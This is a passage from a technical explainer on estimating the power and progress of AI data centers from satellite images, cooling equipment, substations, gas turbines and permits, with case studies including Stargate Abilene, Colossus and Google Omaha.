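| CMH-02-1 | July 12, 2025 | Nov 13, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | Dec 31, 2026 |
| CMH-02-2 | Feb 21, 2026 | Mar 24, 2026 | Dec 31, 2027 | May 11, 2027 |
| CLT04 | Mar 13, 2026 | None yet | June 30, 2026 | Dec 12, 2027 |

In all three projects with a structure, the forecast falls exactly 413 days after the first structure appeared. For CLT04, it falls 639 days after clearing. The median forecast in these examples seems to be the date of the latest milestone plus a fixed historical interval. The building's size, the state of its roof and the arrival of chillers appear not to affect it.

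This method works well for catching impossible opening dates. For example, CLT04 had no structure ten weeks before it was supposed to open. The method is much less reliable for distinguishing a project that will be on time from one that will be four months late, because build times could easily vary by that much. The 40 percent figure depends on a three-month threshold, so it probably includes both projects with impossible dates and projects that are harder to judge.

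Whether a project counts as late depends partly on the dates companies announce. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) measures delays by comparing progress with the date in a company's earnings guidance or in the records of a partner, IIR Energy. A project can therefore count as late because its builders are slow or because its announced date was never realistic.

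Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis raised this objection to a similar estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports Sightline's warning that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late and that up to 11 GW showed no signs of construction. SemiAnalysis replied that nearly all of the capacity in question was speculative and had never been likely to open in 2026. Its own year-end forecast had changed by only about 1 percent for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for leased ones.

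SemiAnalysis sells a competing product, but its objection is sound. It applies less strongly to SynMax, whose named examples all had crews at work. Forty percent also wouldn't be far out of line with experience. More than a quarter of the capacity expected in 2025 missed its completion date, according to figures from the energy analysis firm Currence reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026).

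### What happened to the projects

By June 2026, SynMax's findings were more mixed. Several projects were ahead of their public dates for the next few quarters, but companies had deferred about 4.5 GW to late 2027. Deferrals can hide delays in the statistics because a deferred project counts as on time against its new date. SynMax says it now tracks both the original and current dates.

The newspaper had singled out Shackelford, where Vantage had promised the first building for the second half of 2026. In early April, SynMax saw six cleared plots and construction on only one. But Cleanview counted five buildings under construction on April 13, and Epoch AI counted three with steel going up by April 14. SynMax may have used an older or coarser image, or a stricter definition of construction.

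SynMax's and Epoch AI's forecasts for the first building were closer to each other than to the promised date. SynMax thought December 2026 was the earliest possible date, but comparable projects suggested late 2027. Epoch AI estimated August 2027 by adding six months for installation and commissioning to the completion date in a state filing, February 15, 2027. OpenAI and Oracle insisted that the work was on schedule. Part of the dispute is over what the promised date means. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Vantage's date is for handing the building to its tenant, not for running computers in it. Even so, the completion date in the filing is after the end of 2026.

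*Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that construction was well under way by October 18. On November 19, Texas issued a permit for 2,582 MW of gas engines to power the campus. The previous permit covered 709 MW, enough for about three buildings at 200 MW each, so the wait for the larger permit did not necessarily delay the first building. The available evidence favors a 2027 opening.

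The other site the newspaper named is in Milam County, also in Texas, where SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is building a 1.2 GW campus for OpenAI. Clearing began in September 2025, and by March 23, 2026 the first building had steel and part of a roof. According to filings, that building was due for delivery in October 2026. In July the site still had no IT power, and Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be finished at the end of 2028. Epoch AI had added a year to the date its median build time would suggest, because delays are more common than early finishes.

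### From a finished roof to working capacity

A data hall can have a finished roof before its cooling equipment arrives. At a New Jersey site that DataOne was developing for the cloud company Nebius, builders used prefabricated concrete parts to put up the shell remarkably fast. The target was 50 MW by September 2025 and 100 MW by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis' images showed chillers for only 25 MW being installed on the roof in September, and builders were still installing the second batch on December 15. An analyst who estimated capacity from the shell would have credited the first building with twice the power it could use.

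A site may also lack power while its buildings go up. In April, Cleanview saw no generating equipment at Shackelford, even though one building was getting its roof and the campus was to rely on its own gas plant. The roof was evidence of a future data center, but the site had no capacity yet.

Even when a site's outdoor equipment is in place, images may not show whether its buildings are operating. In March 2026, Buildings 5 to 8 at Stargate Abilene had roofs and the substation looked complete, but crews were still fitting out the interiors, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). In April, Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight buildings were operational and put the campus's IT power at 421 MW. An analyst who assumed that all eight roofed buildings were operational would have estimated about twice as much power.

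## Estimating heat load from cooling equipment

A data hall has to remove heat as fast as its computers produce it, so its cooling equipment limits the power those computers can use. Epoch AI has built a model that estimates megawatts from the cooling equipment visible in an image. An analyst has to identify the type of equipment before using the model, because a fan on one kind of machine can remove several times as much heat as a similar fan on another.

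### How the machines work

An air-cooled chiller contains a complete refrigeration circuit. Water from the data hall warms a cold refrigerant until it boils. A compressor squeezes the vapor, which makes it hotter than the outdoor air. Fans then blow outdoor air over coils in which the vapor condenses and gives up its heat. The compressor uses a lot of electricity, but it lets the chiller cool water below the outdoor air temperature.

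An air-cooled condenser is the outdoor part of a refrigeration circuit. It has the coils and fans, while the part that chills the water is usually indoors. A dry cooler has no refrigeration circuit, so it cannot make the water colder than the outdoor air.

All of these machines remove heat only by warming air:

Heat removed per second = mass of air moved per second × specific heat of air × rise in air temperature

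A kilogram of air absorbs about 10 kilojoules when it warms by 10 °C. A cooling tower removes more heat with the same amount of air because it sprays warm water over a porous filling, where some of the water evaporates. If each kilogram of air also picks up 15 grams of water vapor, it carries off another 36 kilojoules, bringing the total to more than four times the heat removed by warming alone.

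### Telling them apart from above

| Equipment | How it removes heat | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Refrigeration, then air over coils | A long box with many small fans in a grid |
| Air-cooled condenser | Air over refrigerant coils | Rows of fans, which may be small or large |
| Dry cooler | Air over water pipes | Much like a chiller or a condenser |
| Cooling tower | Mainly evaporation | A block with one or a few large fans |

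Chillers and cooling towers are usually easy to tell apart in a sharp image, but other distinctions are harder. A chiller's compressors often sit underneath its fans, so the chiller can look like a dry cooler from directly above. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to identify the exact type.

*Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*, by Barth, Menberg and colleagues, describes software trained to find cooling equipment on city roofs. Some cooling towers, called "forced draft" towers, push air in from the bottom or side and have no visible fan. The signs of one are a metal grid on top and pipes or fan housings beside it. The software was somewhat worse at finding these towers than those with a fan on top.

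Water use can help show whether a site has cooling towers or dry coolers. Barth and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a tower at full load needs fresh water equal to about 2 percent of the flow through it. A large site with towers can therefore need millions of gallons on a hot day, while dry coolers need almost none. Utility or permit records may show this demand. Climate is a weaker clue. Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer* notes that dry coolers suit places where water is scarce and evaporative systems work best in dry, cool climates.

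### From fans to megawatts

Once the analyst knows the type, the model takes the number of fans on each unit, their diameter and the floor area the unit covers. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that gives the typical capacity of a product with those features. For air-cooled chillers, the formula predicts capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate formula. The analyst then multiplies by the number of units and converts the result to power:

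IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Suppose 60 chillers stand beside a hall, the regression estimates that each can remove 1.8 MW of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.1. Together, the chillers can remove 108 MW of heat. Dividing by the overhead gives about 98 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of about 137 MW.

Epoch AI's explanation of the model does not give a value for the cooling overhead, which accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The overhead must be more than 1 and less than the peak PUE.

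SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* attributes typically 60 to 80 percent of non-IT electricity use to the cooling system, and the rest to electrical losses, lighting and offices. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site draws an extra 0.4 MW for every megawatt of IT power. If the 20 to 40 percent not used for cooling becomes heat indoors, the overhead is between 1.08 and 1.16. At a peak PUE of 1.2, it is between 1.04 and 1.08. These ranges are approximate because some electrical losses occur outdoors and some of the cooling system's pumps and fans are indoors. But the overhead is probably a small source of error compared with the capacity of each unit.

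The peak PUE matters more for facility power, and it depends on the type of cooling. Barth and colleagues collected efficiency figures from case studies of 61 cooling systems. On average, the air-cooled systems removed 2.7 units of heat per unit of electricity, and the water-cooled systems removed 3.9. At those rates, removing 100 MW of heat would take about 37 MW of electricity with air cooling and 26 MW with water cooling.

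Epoch AI got its default of 1.4 by averaging two figures, 1.44 from an Uptime Institute survey and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis. The Uptime figure is an ordinary PUE, so it could be too low for a peak PUE. But new AI sites may well be more efficient than the older ones in the survey.

### Google Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the model with Google's data center in Omaha, where it reports seven cooling towers on one building, each with two 5.5 m fans. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which Epoch AI compares with an air permit's figure of 144,480 gallons of water per minute.

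An air permit covers cooling towers because droplets that escape from them leave mineral dust in the air, and the regulator needs the water flow to calculate how much. Engineers convert the flow into heat with a unit called the cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts and corresponds to 3 gallons per minute:

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but they cover different numbers of towers. According to NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator, the 144,480 gallons per minute is the total for 14 towers, seven on each of two buildings. Each tower has two fan compartments that handle 5,160 gallons per minute each. The seven towers on one building therefore handle 72,240 gallons per minute, equivalent to 106 MW, about half the 210.5 MW that Epoch AI gives for them.

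The model's output was probably for both buildings, and Epoch AI attributed it to one by mistake. Epoch AI's database entry for Omaha supports this, since it lists the IT power of each building as 79 MW, which is plausible with 106 MW of cooling but much too low for 210.5 MW. Alternatively, the model may have overestimated the towers' capacity by a factor of two, and Epoch AI may have later relied on the permit instead. The entry doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it lists both the model and regulatory filings among its sources.

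Even if the match is real, the 212 MW capacity is calculated from the permit rather than measured, and it assumes that the towers cool the water by 10 °F (about 5.6 °C). If they cooled the same flow by 7 °C, their capacity would be about 267 MW.

The Omaha figures also provide a rough check on the cooling overhead. Dividing 106 MW by 79 MW gives 1.34, which is higher than the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes by default for Google. A building can't produce more heat than the electricity it draws, so either the towers have spare capacity or the default is too low for this site.

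Part of the gap arises because the ton used for cooling towers is 25 percent larger than the ton used for chillers. The difference allows for the heat that the indoor chiller's compressor adds, which the tower must remove along with the heat from the hall. Subtracting this allowance leaves the seven towers with capacity for about 85 MW of heat from the building and lowers the ratio to 1.07, which is within the range worked out above for a peak PUE of 1.2. An analyst who divides a cooling tower's capacity by an overhead meant for chillers will therefore overestimate IT power by about a quarter.

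An error in the Omaha estimate could affect estimates for other sites. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* gives 237 MW of IT power for three buildings in Iowa, or 79 MW each, the same as at Omaha. The third building also has seven towers, though they are more spread out and the tower models vary slightly between buildings.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI found from product specifications that a cooling unit's actual capacity can range from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on operating conditions such as air and water temperatures. The errors it has found in practice are smaller. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and the estimates were nearly perfect. In others it had a reference value, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value.

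Errors at new sites will probably be larger than the range of 77 to 118 percent suggests, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The largest error was higher before that tuning. If Omaha is one of the two nearly perfect cases, its result also depends on how one resolves the confusion over the towers.

Epoch AI's general margin for its IT power estimates, a factor of 1.4 in four cases out of five, is a better guide to a new site. For an estimate of 200 MW, the range is 143 to 280 MW. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95 percent of estimates would be within a factor of about 1.7, and fewer than 1 in 100 would be wrong by more than a factor of two. Large errors are probably more common than that, because a bell curve doesn't account for analysts misidentifying the equipment.

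The Federation of American Scientists gives a wider range for Colossus, citing Epoch AI calculations of about 200 to 500 MW. The published expected capacity was 300 MW.

The Manhattan study is the best outside test of the approach. Barth and colleagues fitted regressions to 527 models of air-cooled condenser and 959 models of cooling tower, using the number of fans for the condensers and floor area for the towers. They then compared the predictions with equipment of known capacity, before making any adjustments:

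| | Air-cooled chillers | Cooling towers |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A research campus in Germany | Manhattan |
| Number of units | 36 | 596 |
| True total capacity | 14.9 MW | 2,300 MW |
| Error in the total | 7.7% too high | 23% too high |
| Average error, weighted by capacity | 18.5% | 48% |

Estimates for chillers were accurate, especially above 400 kW, where the error never exceeded 25 percent. But the largest chiller tested had a capacity of 1.2 MW, and the 24-fan units at Stargate Abilene are probably bigger. The tower formula was less accurate and generally overestimated the capacity of towers above 16 MW. Based on the permit's figures, each tower at Omaha has a capacity of about 15 MW, just below that level.

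Most of the error came from converting fan counts or tower floor area into cooling capacity, because machines that look alike can have different coils, motors and fill. On test images, the software's total count of condenser fans and its total floor area for cooling towers were each within 1 percent of the true values.

Errors are also less likely to cancel on a data-center campus than across a city. For a single building in Manhattan, the typical uncertainty was 51 percent, but for the whole borough it was less than 2 percent, because thousands of independent errors largely cancel. A data center may have a hundred chillers of the same model, so if the regression is 20 percent too high for one, it is 20 percent too high for all of them.

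Comparisons within a campus are more reliable than the totals, because differences between buildings can still be informative even if the model misjudges the capacity of every chiller. At Abilene, Epoch AI noticed that some buildings had the same design as earlier ones but slightly larger chillers. It inferred that they held the same number of servers, each drawing slightly more power, which was consistent with Nvidia's newer B300 chip, then entering service.

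### The Fairwater mistake

Epoch AI's largest published error came from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook the outdoor units for cooling towers and applied the tower formula, which gave 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch recognized that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

Epoch AI's July 2026 estimate for the campus was 369 MW of IT power, so the tower formula was wrong by a factor of about four. That is roughly the expected difference between a fan that cools by evaporation and a similar one that only warms air. Inconsistent terminology may add to the confusion, since Barth and colleagues note that some publications call air-cooled condensers "cooling towers".

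The result here was obviously too high, but the same mistake on a small part of a campus might have produced a total that looked reasonable. It therefore helps to compare every estimate with the building's floor area and with the power that similar buildings use.

### Spare, idle and unfinished equipment

Operators usually install more cooling than they need, so the site can keep running when a unit fails or needs maintenance. If a hall needs ten chillers and has twelve, an analyst who counts them all will overestimate its power by 20 percent. The analyst can't tell the spare units from the others in an image, and the operator may run all twelve at reduced speed. The Federation of American Scientists points out that images don't show how fast the fans turn.

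Builders can also install cooling equipment before the IT equipment it will cool. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes an image showing 17 cooling units already on the roof of a building with an unfinished shell. Epoch AI put the whole site's IT power at only 16 MW at that point. Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* records no IT power when builders had finished about half of the first building's cooling towers.

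Counting every building with cooling towers can overstate the power in use, because some may still be under construction. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes two buildings on Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia that had cooling towers in March 2026, though a crane still stood over one of them. Epoch AI counted only the other, for 42 MW, and added the second in May, when the estimate rose to 87 MW. Counting both in March would have given about twice the power in use. Epoch AI also excluded the northern part of the campus because that part lacked the cooling capacity that AI computers need.

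### Hot weather and warmer water

The same machine removes different amounts of heat in different climates. A dry cooler's capacity, at a given fan speed, is roughly proportional to a difference in temperature:

Dry cooler capacity ∝ temperature of the incoming water − temperature of the outdoor air

Water at 55 °C is 20 °C warmer than the air when the air is at 35 °C, but only 10 °C warmer when the air is at 45 °C. A dry cooler in the Gulf may therefore have half the capacity of an identical one in a milder climate. Chillers also lose capacity in hot weather, but less steeply, because the compressor can use more electricity to raise the refrigerant's temperature further.

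A cooling tower's performance also depends on humidity. Evaporation cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Air at 40 °C with 15 percent humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 21 °C, while air at 32 °C with 75 percent humidity has one of about 28 °C, so a tower works better in the hotter, drier air.

With liquid cooling, the water reaching the outdoor equipment can be warmer, because coolant that runs directly over the chips can be much warmer than the air that cools ordinary servers. If the outdoor air is at 35 °C, raising the incoming water from 45 °C to 55 °C doubles the temperature difference and so roughly doubles the capacity of a dry cooler, even though the cooler has the same fans and looks the same from above.

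The gain for an air-cooled chiller is smaller because its coils must also release the compressor's heat. Suppose a chiller removes 3 MW of heat from the hall for each megawatt the compressor uses. Its coils then release 4 MW, of which 75 percent came from the hall. With warmer water, the compressor has less work to do. If the chiller could remove 6 MW per megawatt, the hall's share would rise to 86 percent, and the same coils could serve about 14 percent more load. The compressor's capacity would also rise, because warmer refrigerant vapor is denser and each turn moves more of it.

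Epoch AI does not list water temperature among its model's inputs. Manufacturers commonly rate chillers for water leaving at about 7 °C, far colder than liquid-cooled chips require. A model based on such ratings would tend to underestimate the heat load of a site that uses warmer water, especially if it had replaced its chillers with dry coolers. Warmer water also reduces the electricity needed for cooling, so the default peak PUE could be too high for the same site. The two errors would partly cancel in the estimate of facility power, but the estimate of IT power would still be too low.

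### Cooling that an image doesn't show

Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, but this causes little trouble if their cooling towers are outside. The method fails when a site has no outdoor fans to count, for example because it discharges warm water into a river instead. Epoch AI mentions this option but notes that it can harm wildlife and that the Clean Water Act regulates it in the United States.

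Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside, is a more common exception. Epoch AI's model excludes this design's cooling system because it is harder to analyze from above. The gap is significant because Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks draw more power. Until then, an analyst has to estimate the capacity of these buildings from their generators, substations and permits.

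## Estimating power from substations and generators

An analyst can estimate a data center's power from its electrical equipment without relying on its cooling. Smaller cables carry grid power from the substation to transformers beside each hall, which lower the voltage again for the servers. The analyst can count or measure something at nearly every step.

Engineers rate lines and transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure of voltage times current. Converting to megawatts takes one multiplication:

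Power in MW = MVA × power factor

The power factor is below 1 when the current is out of step with the voltage. Large data centers usually keep it at about 0.95 or higher, so 100 MVA is about 95 MW.

### From the line to the hall

A standard transmission circuit has three phases, and its capacity depends on its voltage and the current its wires can carry without overheating:

Capacity = √3 × voltage × current

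A 138-kilovolt (kV) circuit carrying 1,000 amperes delivers about 240 MVA. A 345 kV circuit usually has at least two wires per phase, and at 2,000 amperes it delivers about 1,200 MVA. Higher voltages need taller towers and wider gaps between the wires, so an analyst can narrow down the voltage from the towers' shadows, and public grid maps often list it. The line's capacity is only a rough upper limit on the data center's power, because the same line may serve a whole town.

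A switchyard reveals even less because it has no transformers. It shows where lines meet but not how much of their power the site can use, so the analyst has to follow the cables to the transformers.

A transformer's size is a rough guide to its rating. For transformers of the same shape and materials, the voltage rises with the cross-section of the iron core and the current with the cross-section of the windings. Each cross-section grows as the square of the length, so

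Rating ∝ length⁴

A transformer's rating scales roughly with the fourth power of its length. A transformer with twice the rating is therefore only about 19 percent longer, and overestimating the length by 10 percent overestimates the rating by 46 percent. Real transformers depart from this rule because higher voltages need more insulation and larger units need more radiators. Comparing a transformer with others of known rating at the same voltage is safer.

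One transformer can also have two ratings. Virginia Transformer's company magazine, *CURRENT* (2026), lists a 115-to-34.5 kV unit with a base rating of 50 MVA and a top rating of 83.3 MVA. The top rating normally applies when fans or pumps cool the oil. An analyst who identified the model correctly but used the wrong rating would be off by a factor of 1.67.

Analysts can overcount transformers at the highest voltages, where utilities sometimes use a separate tank for each phase. A row of four tanks may be one transformer and a spare phase rather than four transformers.

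Substations in China and the Gulf are often indoors, so analysts may be unable to count their transformers. Near Khazna's site at Ajman, for example, the local utility's power facility is a rectangular building with a white roof. The Federation of American Scientists notes that such a building may hold gas-insulated switchgear, which is much more compact than open-air equipment, so the building's footprint is a poor guide to its capacity. The cables usually still come out of the building, according to Epoch AI, so the main clue to capacity is the line voltage.

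### Four transformers with one spare

Suppose an image shows four transformers at a substation, each with a top rating of 100 MVA. As with cooling, operators usually plan for one unit to fail, so the other three must be able to carry the full load. Some operators are more cautious and install two complete sets. With a power factor of 0.95 and a peak PUE of 1.4, the possibilities are:

| Arrangement | Usable capacity | Facility power | IT power |
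|---|---|---|---|
| No spare | 400 MVA | 380 MW | 271 MW |
| One spare | 300 MVA | 285 MW | 204 MW |
| Two complete sets | 200 MVA | 190 MW | 136 MW |

The image probably can't settle which arrangement is right, any more than it can pick out a spare chiller.

Room for growth lowers the estimate further. Utilities would rather build a substation once than enlarge it every year. If the site has one spare transformer and only two of four planned halls are finished, the halls can use about 142 MW, or 102 MW of IT power. The 142 MW is little more than a third of the sum of all four transformer ratings.

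The sum of the ratings is an upper bound on the grid power a site can draw for long periods, if the analyst uses the top ratings. The site's total power can exceed this sum if it also has its own generators.

### The grid supply at Colossus 1

The power supply of Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, is unusually well documented. In July 2024 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), published a Google Earth image marking two substations. The existing one to the northeast could supply 8 MW, and a future one to the northwest would supply 150 MW. In an image from October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists saw another substation to the southeast, about as large as the northwestern one, and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

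The utility's figures support that inference. MLGW (2025) stated that it was delivering 150 MW to the site and building another substation to supply a further 150 MW. Because it published these figures in May, five months before the image, the case shows that the method can give the right answer but is not an example of a successful prediction.

MLGW also said that the northwestern substation was delivering 142 MW. The Federation treats the difference from 150 MW as a sign that images give only approximate capacities. A simpler explanation is that xAI had approval for 150 MW in total and was already getting 8 MW from the older substation. The 142 MW would then be the rest of the approved amount, rather than the limit of the equipment.

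Data Center Dynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee* reports a plan to raise the 8 MW to 50 MW for $760,000, compared with $24 million for the new 150 MW substation. An upgrade that cheap might be hard to see in overhead imagery.

A substation may also be finished before it is allowed to deliver power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that the southeastern substation looked complete in September 2025 but did not appear to be connected to the building. By February 11, 2026, red cables linked the two. That month the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that supplies MLGW, authorized up to 150 MW more for xAI, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. Epoch AI had assumed the power arrived in early November, which was probably three months too early unless TVA provided a temporary supply.

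The site also has batteries, which can look like generators because both come in rows of pale containers. Batteries store power but don't produce it, so an analyst shouldn't count them as part of the power supply. xAI agreed to install them so that it could cut its demand on the grid within 30 minutes of a request from TVA, according to LPM's *TVA approves power agreement for Elon Musk’s supercomputer* (2024).

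A battery installation's power rating is also hard to infer from the number of units. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 168 Tesla Megapacks totaling 324 MW (about 1.9 MW each) for May 2025, but 119 totaling about 120 MW (about 1 MW each) a year later. Tesla has sold versions with discharge times of roughly two and four hours, which could explain the difference, and the versions look much the same from above.

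### Turbines and permits in Memphis

xAI ran Colossus 1 partly on gas turbines while it waited for grid power. The Federation identified the turbines by their round exhaust stacks, the square gray filters on their air inlets, and a row of mushroom-cap shapes beyond the filters.

At least 24 of the 35 turbines in the aerial photographs from spring 2025 still appeared in a satellite image from July 1, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025). On October 19, the Federation counted 12.

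The Federation says the 35 turbines clearly violated permits for 15, which it dates to 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center's chronology contradicts this. When the center asked the county health department for the site's permits in August 2024, the department found none. xAI did not receive its permit for 15 turbines until July 2025, so in the spring it had only applied for that permit and had no permitted turbines.

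The main dispute was whether the turbines needed a permit at all. The health department treated temporary turbines as exempt and, according to the Tri-State Defender, maintained that xAI had met all applicable environmental rules. In December 2025 the county's air pollution board dismissed the center's appeal as moot, without settling the question. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable or temporary turbines require permits. The center was a party to the dispute, but the agency's statement supports its reading of the law.

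The October image shows that xAI had fewer turbines than its permit allowed, but not what they were for. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supported the project, described the 15 permitted turbines as emergency backup. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power at 340 MW. Even at a peak PUE of 1.2, the site would need 408 MW, 108 MW more than its two 150 MW grid allotments combined. At 16.5 MW each, seven of the 12 turbines would have to run to make up the difference. Average demand is lower than capacity, so the grid may be enough on most days, but at full load the turbines would be part of the main supply.

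### Counting 59 turbines at Southaven

An analyst may have to search beyond the campus to find a data center's generators. The turbines for Colossus 2 are at a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and power lines carry their electricity to the data center. According to Cleanview, Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026.

To estimate the output of such a plant, an analyst identifies each turbine's model and multiplies by its nameplate capacity:

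Plant capacity = sum of (number of turbines of each model × nameplate capacity)

The shape of a generator's inlet filters, the number and position of its stacks, and the length of its trailer or foundation help identify the model. Permits and purchase orders narrow the choice. At Colossus 1, Cleanview identified the 12 remaining turbines as Solar SMT-130s, rated at about 16.5 MW each, for a total of 198 MW.

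In satellite images from mid-May 2026, Cleanview counted 59 turbines at Southaven and estimated their capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts (GW), an average of 22 MW each. The models included the Solar Titan 130 and the GE TM2500. The capacity estimate depends heavily on identifying the models correctly. If all 59 turbines were 16.5 MW machines, the total would be 0.97 GW, and if all were 35 MW, it would be 2.1 GW.

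Other counts from that spring were lower. The groups that sued xAI in April believed there were 33 turbines, and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality then confirmed 46. Cleanview's own chronology also adds up to 46, with 27 turbines (495 MW) in late 2025 and 19 more (about 500 MW) between March and May. The 13 turbines beyond those 46 would have to supply about 300 MW, or 23 MW each, which is plausible for these models. xAI was adding turbines quickly, so the counts may differ mostly because they were made on different dates.

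The department had also issued a permit in March for 41 permanent turbines:

| Model | Number | Nameplate capacity each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 130 | 17 | 16.5 MW | 280 MW |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 35 MW | 560 MW |
| ProEnergy PE6000 | 8 | 50 MW | 400 MW |

All 59 turbines in the image were temporary units. xAI had not installed any of the 41 turbines in the permit by mid-May, so subtracting 41 from 59 doesn't show how many were illegal. The department considered the temporary units exempt for up to a year because they sat on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that they count as stationary under federal law because they can't move themselves. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* that a federal court has since refused to dismiss the lawsuit over them.

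Nameplate capacity overstates what a plant can deliver on a summer afternoon. Makers usually rate gas turbines at an air temperature of 15 °C, and at 35 °C the thinner air can cut their output by 10 to 20 percent. That would reduce 1.3 GW to between 1.04 and 1.17 GW, before allowing for any turbines under repair. Supplying 946 MW of IT power, the August estimate in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, would leave little spare capacity, though more turbines may have arrived by then.

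### Backup generators and air permits

Diesel generators are easy to count in an image, but their capacity is hard to estimate because containers hide the engines. Generators for large data centers are commonly rated at 2 to 3 MW each, so the 238 in the plans for one of Amazon's sites could supply 476 to 714 MW.

An air permit can remove most of that uncertainty. Diesel generators pollute, so data centers in the United States normally need a permit for them, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Epoch AI used the blueprints in one such application to study the first two buildings at Stargate Abilene.

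Operators have often installed enough backup generators to carry the whole site at peak load, so the generators' total capacity was a fair estimate of facility power. Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI data centers, where backup capacity may be far below peak load. One likely reason is that a company can interrupt training and resume it from a saved copy, whereas a service that answers customers' requests has to stay up. Batteries and gas turbines can also replace some of the diesel generators.

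On-site generating capacity can be far below a campus's power demand. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* gives the initial capacity of the Abilene gas plant as 360 MW, based on permit documents, and suggests that the turbines may first help run the site and later serve as backup. The campus needs about 1,200 MW, so an analyst who assumed that the plant could back up the whole site would underestimate the campus's demand by 70 percent.

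Permits describe plans, which can change. A permit for 200 generators is evidence that the owner intends to build a large site, but analysts need an image to count how many have arrived.

### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI could compare the electrical equipment at Abilene with several other kinds of evidence. The campus has a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, and a newer one rated at 1 GW. Together they can supply 1,200 MW, or 150 MW for each of the eight buildings. Adding the gas plant would raise the total to 1,560 MW, or 195 MW per building, but would probably count some of the same demand twice.

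The smaller substation could also have misled an analyst early on. Epoch AI judged it sufficient for the first two buildings, yet estimates their facility power at 288 MW. Both buildings were operational by late December 2025, when the 1 GW substation was still unfinished. Without the turbines, they would have been 88 MW short at full load, although the substation might have been nearly enough at typical use.

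The number of chips gives another estimate. Crusoe, which built the campus, disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI converts chips to power with the formula

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

where the last factor covers IT equipment other than the AI servers. Crusoe also reported 103 MW of IT power per building. For the two disclosures to agree, each GPU and its share of the server must draw about 1.8 kilowatts, or 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72. That is reasonable for the racks in question. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 103 MW of IT power needs 144 MW of facility power.

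Epoch AI used six sources, some of them direct reports of power and others based on its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The lowest estimate is 5 percent below that value, and the highest is 29 percent above it. Across eight buildings, using the highest estimate would add 344 MW, more than the entire grid supply of Colossus 1.

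The six sources are probably not fully independent, since reports of the site's power, the number of chips and the size of the substations may all be based on the same plans. In September 2026 Oracle said it had delivered six buildings totaling 618 MW, again 103 MW each. This supports the figure for IT power but doesn't test the allowance for cooling and losses. With 103 MW of IT power, a building would need 134 MW at a peak PUE of 1.3 and 155 MW at 1.5.

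## Heat, exhaust and other signs that a site is running

Chillers, substations and generators show how much power a data center could use, but not whether it is using any. To tell whether a site is running, an analyst needs to see something that changes when the servers switch on, such as warmer equipment, spinning fans, water vapor, exhaust or staff cars.

### What a thermal camera records

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a hotter surface gives off more:

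Radiated power = emissivity × σ × area × temperature⁴

Here σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and the temperature is in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Emissivity is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the surface emits radiation compared with a perfect emitter. A thermal camera records the radiation from each pixel, and software converts it to a temperature by assuming an emissivity.

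A wrong assumption about emissivity can make running equipment look idle. Suppose two panels are both at 47 °C under a clear night sky that radiates like a surface at −9 °C. If one is painted and has an emissivity of 0.95, it will appear to be about 45 °C. If the other is bare metal with an emissivity of 0.3, it will appear to be about 11 °C because it mostly reflects the cold sky.

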